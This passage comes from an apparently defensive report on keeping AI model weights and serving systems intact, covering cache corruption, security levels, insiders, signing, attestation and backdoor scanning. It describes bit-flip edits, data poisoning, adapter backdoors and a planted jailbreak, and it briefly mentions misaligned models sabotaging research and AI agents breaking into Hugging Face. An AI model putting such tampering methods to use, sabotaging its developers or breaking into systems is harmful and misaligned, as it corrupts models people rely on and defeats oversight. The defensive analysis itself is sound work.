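Operators can also limit the damage without checking for corruption. They can recompute popular blocks at regular intervals, though this takes extra computation. vLLM also lets them add a "salt" to requests so that only requests with the same salt share blocks, and OpenAI offers optional keys that separate one customer's cache from another's. When smaller groups share a cache, a corrupted block affects fewer users, but the server has to compute the same prompt more often.

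### From simulation to a physical attack

Yamamoto and Matsuura only simulated the fault. To cause it in real hardware, an attacker would have to meet the usual conditions for Rowhammer on a GPU, find out that the target prompt was in the cache, and flip a suitable bit in a long-lived shared block.

Other researchers have shown the first two of these steps separately, but nobody has shown the last. *CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It triggers chosen behaviour by flipping one bit, but only in the short-lived cache of a single request.

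Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and offered a patch. The maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. In September, they confirmed a related vulnerability that Wang, Boy and colleagues had found and described in *BlockJack* (2026). It affects the table the server uses to look up which blocks each request should read. If a fault changes an entry in that table, one person's request can read part of another person's text.

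In simulated tests of a medical assistant, corrupted cache blocks made models answer one patient's question using another patient's symptoms. The assistant no longer told a patient with crushing chest pain, a numb arm and cold sweats to seek immediate care, and instead said the pain seemed related to food and stress. Across seven models and 248 scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of replies recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the question. The rate depended on the model and on which of five AI judges rated the replies.

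The researchers also used Rowhammer to cause the fault physically, on a version of vLLM that runs on a CPU. In 70 of 142 attempts, the table entry changed as planned, and 60 of those changes had the expected effect on the reply. But they used a kernel module to place the table in vulnerable memory and paused the server during each attempt. They have not shown a complete attack on a GPU.

vLLM's proposed patch compares each table entry with a separate record before using it, and it rejected every corrupted entry in the researchers' tests. Ordinary software bugs can break the same rules about which request may read which block. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a checker for such bugs that covered all 29 known cases in vLLM and another serving system, SGLang, and found eight new violations. It increased the time per token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Since it tracks permissions and whether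 data has been written, it would presumably miss a flipped bit inside a block that a request is allowed to read.

The medical replies are a clear case of misattribution, but each corrupted table entry affects only one request. The misattribution also doesn't require a fault in the model's binding mechanism, which can work normally on the wrong patient's words.

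## Security levels for model weights: theft and tampering

Anyone who can publish a web page can attempt a prompt injection, but most other attacks on a model's internals require write access to a saved file, the software that runs the model or a machine's memory. The security of the company that develops or hosts the model determines how hard that access is to get. The best-known security scale runs from level 1 to level 5. It was designed to prevent theft, so a high level doesn't guarantee protection against tampering.

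### RAND's five levels

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. These include guessing a password, bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment and sending in soldiers. The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for five kinds of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each kind.

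| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storage of weights on servers only; logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; hardware protection for logs |
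| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; strict limits on suppliers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen if someone leaves a poorly protected copy on another server.

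The researchers considered only the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. They acknowledged that integrity also matters but put it outside their scope, and they left out poisoned training data because it is unlikely to help a thief. A separate RAND table of security controls also deals mainly with theft. It recommends encrypting the weights to address four threats, of which three are forms of theft or extraction and one is an attack on the supply chain.

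### Copying a model and changing it

RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the system, a thief needs 200 days to copy it out. Size doesn't protect against tampering in this way. PrisonBreak flipped at most 25 bits, and a list of their positions fits in about 200 bytes. Limiting outgoing data also doesn't prevent changes made inside the system.

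A hospital that runs an open-weight model has good reason to protect its copy from tampering, because an attacker who altered it could mislead the hospital's doctors, even though anyone could download a correct copy. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. That is right for theft, since nobody needs to steal a file they can download, but not for tampering.

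Secrecy helps somewhat against tampering. The SBFA and TFL attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's exact weights, and PrisonBreak worked less well when Coalson and colleagues had to find the bits to flip using a related model. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes precise changes harder for outsiders, but not for an employee who can read the weights.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, begins to turn the top level into detailed requirements. The task force is a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

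The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. Twenty of the controls are in the two families that cover communications and the supply chain. All but one of the 43 adapt entries in a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for high-security organisations. Unlike RAND, Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

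One security design puts a company's most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. Everything that works directly with the weights has to run in an enclave, including training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal mechanisms).

The public cannot reach any part of the network, because the main use Thiergart and colleagues envisage is a company whose models do AI research internally. A chatbot that summarises leases for outside customers would have to run elsewhere, so the standard could protect its weights only until they left the enclave. RAND noted the same difficulty in 2024, writing that supporting production models at SL5 would take more research and development.

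### Controls on changing a model

Several of the 43 controls would make weights harder to change as well as to copy. The most direct is dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action before it happens. For operations on weights, at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest level of clearance.

One way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic key. Suppose that the key to a model's weights is 1011. One custodian holds 0110 and the other holds 1101, and the system combines them with the operation $\oplus$, which gives 1 wherever two digits differ:

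$$0110 \oplus 1101 = 1011$$

Neither custodian can work out the key alone, because each possible value of the missing half would give a different key. Real keys are far longer, but the principle is the same.

Dual authorisation works only if the second person can tell what they are approving. Nobody could spot Lazarus's seven edited neurons by looking at a file of billions of numbers, so the approver needs evidence that the file came from an authorised training run and that nobody has changed it since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of independent check before a model goes into production, along with a record of who approved it, what tests it went through and how it should behave.

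Separation of duties divides a process among several people. One engineer might train a model, another test it and a third deploy it, so that none of them alone can get a secret change to customers. It is not among the 43 controls in Thiergart and colleagues' draft, but the draft covers only measures that need years of preparation, and they expect companies to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well.

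At SL3, even authorised people work with the weights only through a restricted interface, which offers a few simple operations and makes copying difficult. The interface can also prevent tampering if it has no command for overwriting a weight. But RAND designed the measure against copying, and an interface could do that job while still letting a user fine-tune or steer the model.

The SL5 draft goes further by banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves. A researcher who wants to alter a model's activations there has to write a program, put it through testing and get it cryptographically signed as approved, instead of typing commands directly. This would make the binding experiments much slower, since researchers normally try many small changes in quick succession.

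The signing rule applies to code, but a steering vector is a list of numbers. If a signed program reads its vector from a separate file, somebody could change the model's behaviour by editing that file, without changing the program. A company that uses steering would therefore need to control its vectors as strictly as its code.

Other controls protect the AI chips. The chip must keep the host machine out of any memory that holds sensitive data, and even a host administrator must be unable to override this. That would close off much of the access that Eclypsium describes. The chip must also accept only signed code, so Stealthium's malicious Python module would have trouble running. This should also help against Rowhammer, since the attacker has to run a program on the GPU.

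Commercial hardware doesn't yet meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the main processor, whereas they want the AI chip to control it. They also point out that an intruder might combine several approved operations to do something that nobody approved. Their draft discusses this mainly as a way to leak data, but an intruder could presumably change data the same way.

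Logging doesn't stop a change, but it helps investigators find out who made it. An intruder will naturally want to edit the log, so the draft calls for tamper-evident logging as part of the checks on AI chips. A common method is to give each entry a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$th entry and $H$ is the hash function. If someone alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the defender has to keep a recent hash somewhere else. SL4 deals with the same problem by protecting logs in hardware.

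A log can only record events that the system detects. It may show that an engineer loaded a new checkpoint, but it won't show a bit flipped by Rowhammer, because no program issued a write to that memory location.

### How many people to trust

Insiders are the hardest attackers to keep out, because some employees need access to do their jobs. SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to address them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but not on how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

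A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that each person with access has an independent 1% chance of being willing to sabotage the model. If one person can act alone, the chance that at least one of $n$ people would do it is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is 1%. If the change needs two people, subtracting the chance of exactly one saboteur gives

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

| People with access | Chance of sabotage if one person can act alone | Chance of sabotage if two must cooperate |
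|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

Reducing the number of people and requiring two approvals both help a great deal, and they work best together. The figures are only illustrative. They assume that everyone acts independently and that any two saboteurs would find each other. A foreign intelligence service could recruit both custodians, and a custodian could approve a harmful change by mistake.

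Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives. A chief executive may be able to override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the review that follows. Dual authorisation offers little protection if one of the two people can fire the other. Junior engineers have less authority, but those who work on training may handle the data and weights every day without attracting attention.

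An AI system can be an insider too. Both teams worry that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, might sabotage the research it works on. Thiergart and colleagues let models run their own experiments outside the weight enclaves, where code doesn't need full human review. They expect many of their defences against states to work against misaligned models too, but their draft has none designed specifically for such models.

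### Poisoned data and direct tampering

Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI security has neglected integrity. Companies lose money when their models go offline, so they have a strong commercial reason to maintain availability. RAND's levels provide a framework for confidentiality. But Banerjee and Aarne say integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance. The SL5 draft fills part of that gap, although it covers only the highest level.

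They expect most attacks on integrity to involve poisoned training data, partly because an outsider can plant it without breaking into anything. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

Poisoning may also take very little text. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters using just 250 malicious documents. At about 1,150 tokens each, those documents contain roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much. For a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the poisoned share of the data would still be only

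$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}150}{(1-0.999) \times 10^{14}} \approx 0.00029\%$$

That estimate assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times the size of the largest model in the experiment. But even if the attacker needed several hundred times as many documents, they would still be a tiny share of the data.

An attacker who plants poisoned text in public data can't control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. An insider who can reach the data for later stages of training has a better chance of success. Banerjee and Aarne describe one recent method, Phantom Transfer, that got past a filter even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked.

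But none of this can affect a model that has finished training, unless it was already poisoned. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model already in use has to change or replace its weights, or interfere with the systems that run it. Direct tampering with deployed models therefore deserves a higher priority than Banerjee and Aarne give it.

They rank it lower because crude changes are easy to detect, but that argument doesn't extend to precise edits. They rely partly on seeing a sharp rise in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For Lazarus, Zeng and colleagues measured a divergence that equals the average rise in loss on text the original model would write. For their refined edit, it was far too small to look like a sharp rise.

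Banerjee and Aarne worry about one kind of direct tampering, the model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. The attacker can do this even after the developer has finished training, and can test the poisoned model before using it.

Attackers need write access to tamper with a deployed model, and getting it is much harder than putting poisoned training data on a public website. Defenders can also compare the deployed weights with a fixed version. Direct tampering may therefore be rarer than poisoning, even if it is the main way to corrupt a finished model.

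Training also rarely ends when a model is released, since developers go on to train new versions, some of them on user feedback. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could provoke bad answers and then give them a thumbs-up, gradually shifting the model's behaviour. A company that protected only its current weights would leave the next version exposed.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and don't expect much interest from criminals, since ransomware and data theft pay better. The steering plugin that promoted chosen brands suggests one exception, because even a small bias in a popular assistant's recommendations could be worth a lot to an advertiser. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises to find out how well companies would withstand a serious attack. Teams from the intelligence services would test the companies' infrastructure while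 private security firms tried to poison their models.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Companies sometimes invite outsiders to work with deep access to their models. Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October 2026. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require some redactions, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto what they publish.

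In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research is studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert alignment or control, either their own or their successors', and has the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

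In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

The terms "employee-like access" and "scoped rules of access" don't make clear whether an evaluator may change a model's internals. Employees' permissions differ, and in a well-run company most can't overwrite the weights that serve customers. The evaluators' published tasks mainly involve reading records, running tests and observing models. The limits that have attracted the most attention concern confidentiality, specifically what evaluators may publish.

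An evaluator may have good reasons to change a model's activations. Feng and Steinhardt, for example, could test their account of binding only by swapping the labels in the activations. A company can allow this on a separate copy of the model, where a mistake or a malicious edit wouldn't reach customers. Clear public terms would cover whether evaluators can change the copy's activations, weights or both, and who checks that nothing from it gets into production.

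Evaluators also add to the number of people a company has to trust. RAND includes approved access among its 38 attack vectors. Under the SL5 draft, a visitor without the highest clearance would need a constant escort wherever people can reach the protected network, and the company would have to log everything the visitor did.

The risk may be worth taking because outsiders can spot problems that a company misses or would rather not report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model can't catch failures that arise earlier in development, such as the behaviour behind OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Such testing has a similar weakness after release, because the company or an intruder could change the model once the test is over.

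### Where the developers stand

RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. Developers had promised stronger security for riskier models in their published policies, but RAND thought these did not yet contain concrete security plans. Many of the experts believed that companies had already adopted a good number of the measures for the lower levels.

Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues were still treating SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029. They want companies to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to, which requires companies to start planning buildings and ordering suitable chips now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the level, proposes a national programme to reach it.

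OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer both contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement shows that the companies take the subject seriously, but not that either has reached a particular security level. According to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

A company's claim to have reached a level would need some checking. RAND describes its levels as a guide, not a standard that an inspector could certify. The SL5 draft sets requirements for secure buildings but lets a company's own security chief certify compliance. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

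### Keeping a map of the mechanisms secret

An attacker who wants to corrupt a particular mechanism has to know where it is. A developer's interpretability team might know this, and perhaps keep a list of important attention heads or a file containing the refusal direction. Such a file is tiny compared with the model, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly slow a thief. Someone could also memorize the most important parts without copying any files.

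RAND has since published a framework for protecting secrets of this general kind, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, lists 44 attack vectors and proposes five security levels. Its main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

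A map of a model's mechanisms only partly fits this definition. Some maps can help improve a model, as when Merullo and colleagues repaired GPT-2 Medium's answers about colours. But a map that couldn't help improve the model could still help someone damage it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let companies decide which insights to protect, and tell them to consider an insight's potential for misuse as well as its value. A company could reasonably decide to protect its maps on those grounds.

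Keeping a map of a model's internal directions secret would have drawbacks. Researchers who build monitors need to know which directions to watch, and outside evaluators need the same knowledge to judge a monitor well. In discussing data filters, Banerjee and Aarne point out that compartmentalisation slows work down and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. For an open-weight model, secrecy would achieve little, since anyone with the skill could make their own map.

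It is also unclear how useful a map would be to an attacker. Li and Subramani found that two methods of locating the circuit for the same task often identified different parts of the model, so a stolen map might point to the wrong ones. SBFA, PrisonBreak and TFL searched for sensitive weights without using a map, which someone with a copy of the model could do without the developer's research.

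## Signatures, attestation and scans: checking that a model is unchanged

Organisational controls make a model harder to change, but they don't show whether somebody has changed it anyway. To find out, a defender has to check the model's files, the machine that loads them, the copy in memory or the model's behaviour.

### From a hash to a signature

The simplest check is to hash a model's file and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.

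A toy hash function shows why changing one weight changes the result. Start from 0. For each weight $w_i$, multiply the running total by 31, add the weight, and keep the remainder after division by 101:

$$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + w_i) \bmod 101$$

For the weights 5, 2 and 7, the totals are 5, 56 and 26, so the hash is 26. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the totals become 5, 57 and 57. Each step uses the previous total, so the change carries through to the end.

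The toy function is easy to defeat, because an attacker who also changed the 7 to 77 would get 26 again. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to have no such shortcut. Without a shortcut, an attacker would have to try about $2^{256}$ altered files to find one with the right hash.

A hash gives little protection if the attacker can replace the published hash along with the file. A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a secret key that only the publisher holds. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends this procedure:

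1. The publisher hashes every file in the release, including the weights and the settings.
2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key.
3. The user checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
4. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

With the small RSA key from the fault-injection example, a manifest whose hash is 2 would get the signature 18. If an attacker alters a weight, the hash changes, perhaps to 3, and the attacker can't work out the matching signature if the key is of realistic size.

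A valid signature proves only that the files are the ones the keyholder signed. CoSAI points out that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If an insider corrupts the binding mechanism before the company signs the model, every customer's check will succeed. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, which would expose a change made between the two signings but not one made during training.

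### Signing in practice

Model signing now has a common format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that covers a model's weights, settings and other parts. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that automatically signs models when developers upload them.

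Far fewer systems check the signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that operators still have to set up verification by hand when they deploy a model. Verification adds too little time to justify skipping it if the software hashes the model during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing 140 gigabytes this way, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing after the download added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again.

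A valid signature can also belong to the wrong version. An attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model that the same publisher signed, perhaps one with a known weakness. Kliukovkin has proposed a check for KServe, an open-source system for running models, that lets an operator specify the exact hash to expect. In strict mode, the check also prevents a model from starting if its signature is missing, since an attacker could have deleted it.

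Signing eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model only if users check the signature and run exactly the files that the developer signed. Many people instead run a quantised copy, which somebody has compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits, and its hash differs from the original's. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk is therefore too strong.

In principle, anyone could verify a quantised copy by repeating the compression and comparing the hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly.

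Rounding is part of the difficulty. Suppose a computer keeps two digits and calculates $1.3 \times 1.3 - 1.7$. If it rounds after each step, 1.69 becomes 1.7 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is −0.01. Such differences can change the stored weights, so two people who honestly compress the same model on different machines may get different files, and a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

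Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories, but the published information was enough for only one. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting that controls rounding and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on one common type of processor. Publishers could easily record both details. However, even a perfect match proves only that the file was compressed from the original model as stated, so if the original was malicious, the compressed file will be too.

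The check can also miss additions to a model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights loaded alongside a model, usually to specialise it for a task. Das (2026), in the summary of a conference talk, describes a 136-kilobyte adapter that put a backdoor in a Cisco security model. The model still passed a byte-for-byte hash comparison, apparently because its original weights were intact. A model with a malicious steering vector added would pass for the same reason.

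*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that signing everything that affects the model's answers, and refusing to load anything unsigned, would block the attack it studies. But it also reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle. They often sign only the weights or the packaged program and leave out the templates that format prompts. Some services also combine models, adapters and templates while they run, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes, so nobody can sign the final combination in advance.

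### Proving what a machine has loaded

A user of a hosted model can't check its files and has to trust that the provider's machine is running the right software. Attestation provides some evidence that it is. The machine's hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the software can't access.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies this to language models. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. The paper's main aim is to let a company run its model on a cloud provider's machines without showing the provider the weights. The model runs in an enclave, a protected environment whose memory even the host machine's operating system can't access. The weights reach it in five steps:

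1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key that decrypts them.
2. A program on the host machine starts the enclave and passes it the encrypted weights.
3. The enclave sends the key service an attestation document, which contains the signed hash of the enclave's software and a temporary public key.
4. If the hash matches approved software, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
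5. The enclave decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected environment, so the weights can stay encrypted on the way.

The host relays messages between the enclave and the key service but can't read the decryption key, which is encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

Attestation is good evidence that approved software is running, but weaker evidence that the model is unchanged. The enclave's software is a general loader that works with many models, so its hash is the same whether the weights are sound or corrupt. AES-GCM, one of the encryption methods the paper mentions, helps by detecting changes to an encrypted file. But an insider who can encrypt files with the right key could supply a corrupted model, and the enclave would load it normally. To prevent that, the loader would also have to check a signature on the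 weights.

Attestation still depends on the cloud provider and the hardware makers to protect the attestation keys and measure the software correctly. Whoever writes and builds the enclave's software could also insert a flaw, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect the code and repeat the build to confirm that they get the same program.

Security depends just as much on who controls the key service. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, edits a policy and gains the right to decrypt the weights. The owner also has to cut off access for retired enclaves, because an attacker could restart an old one that has a known flaw.

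The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the kind of compromised host that Eclypsium describes. The paper is less clear about physical attacks. It lists cold-boot attacks, in which someone recovers data from memory chips soon after cutting the power, among the risks of the underlying hardware, but says that "some, but not all" of these risks may be out of scope, without specifying which. It explicitly excludes the security of the connections between GPUs, which is a significant omission because the largest models run on many GPUs at once.

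The paper also warns that a breakthrough against the encryption or hashing methods could undermine the whole system, as it could with any signature check.

### Checking weights after loading

An attestation document records what the hardware loaded, so it won't show a bit that flips later. Kliukovkin's proposed check has a similar limit. It runs once, before the model starts, and another program with access to the same storage could alter the files afterwards. If only the model server restarts, it reads the files again without a new check.

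Researchers have published several ways to check a model's weights while it is running. *RADAR* (2021) divides a neural network's weights into groups, adds up each group and derives a two-bit checksum from the total. It keeps the checksums in secure memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them, and checks the weights against them as the weights arrive from main memory. With 512 eight-bit weights in a group, this would need one stored bit for every 2,048 bits of weights.

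A checksum this small can miss some changes. If one flip raises a weight by 128 and another lowers a weight in the same group by 128, the total stays the same. *RADAR* makes this harder to exploit by masking the weights before adding them and by grouping weights from different places.

A full hash is much harder to evade but takes longer. *BridgeHammer* (2026) reports a test of SHA-256 on weights already in memory, just before the model used them. The median delay for three small image-recognition networks was 2.42 milliseconds with 262 KiB of weights, 111 milliseconds with 14.3 MiB and 206 milliseconds with 24.3 MiB. At the same speed, hashing an 8-billion-parameter language model with 16-bit weights would take about two minutes.

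That would be acceptable once, at startup, when the researchers ran their check. To catch later changes, the operator has to repeat the check. With hourly checks, a flip at a random moment would go unnoticed for half an hour on average. A machine answering ten requests a second would send 18,000 replies in that time.

*LM-Fix* (2025), designed for language models, compares the output of the model's last layer with stored reference results and repairs damaged weights without reloading the whole model. Unlike a hash, which detects any changed weight, this check detects only faults that affect the output for the reference inputs.

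Hashing has a great advantage in detecting an altered shared mechanism because the defender doesn't need to know where the mechanism is or what the attacker wanted it to do. But hashing the weights doesn't detect corrupted cache blocks, which need a separate check such as the one Yamamoto and Matsuura built.

### Looking for a backdoor

All these comparisons need a trustworthy original. If the developer signed a corrupted model, its files, its loaded software and its weights in memory can all match the approved version. A scan instead looks for signs of tampering in the model itself.

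*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner developed at Microsoft. The scanner exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often repeats some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs and looks for recurring pieces of text that might be triggers.

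It then tests how the model reacts to them. In a backdoored model, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger tends to be weak, and the output becomes more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten most suspicious candidates.

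The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Triggers made 41 of the models output a fixed phrase and the other six write insecure code.

| Model family | Fixed-phrase backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
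| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The results for insecure code are promising, but six models from two families can't show how well the scanner would handle other open-ended behaviour.

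The scanner needs a model's files, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on backdoors with fixed triggers and caution that context-dependent triggers are largely untested. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

An outside experiment illustrates the problem with less rigid triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a set phrase. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. They tested the idea that backdoored models reveal their triggers, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but a scanner that starts by collecting leaked triggers would have found little to collect.

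Direct weight edits could pose a similar difficulty. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples during fine-tuning. A method like Lazarus may leave no such examples for the model to repeat.

An altered shared mechanism with no trigger is further still from what the scanner can detect. For each candidate trigger, the scanner calculates

$$\Delta = |S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}|$$

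where $S$ scores the model's answers with and without the candidate. Suppose a corrupted model swaps the landlord and tenant in 90% of its lease summaries. If $S$ is the share of swapped summaries, it is 90% with any candidate and 90% without, so $\Delta$ is zero. For insecure code, the scanner uses the relative change instead, which would also be zero.

The scanner also has no score for swapped parties, so somebody would have to write one that checks who did what before the scanner could look for misattribution. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, although they present their method as needing no knowledge of what a backdoor does.

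A defender could use such a score to compare the suspect model with a clean version instead of comparing two prompts. If the clean version swapped the parties in 2% of summaries, the difference would be 88 percentage points. But a defender with a trustworthy clean version could usually find the change faster by comparing the two models' weights. If the corruption happened during training, there may be no clean version, and the defender would have to test the model on documents whose correct summaries are known.
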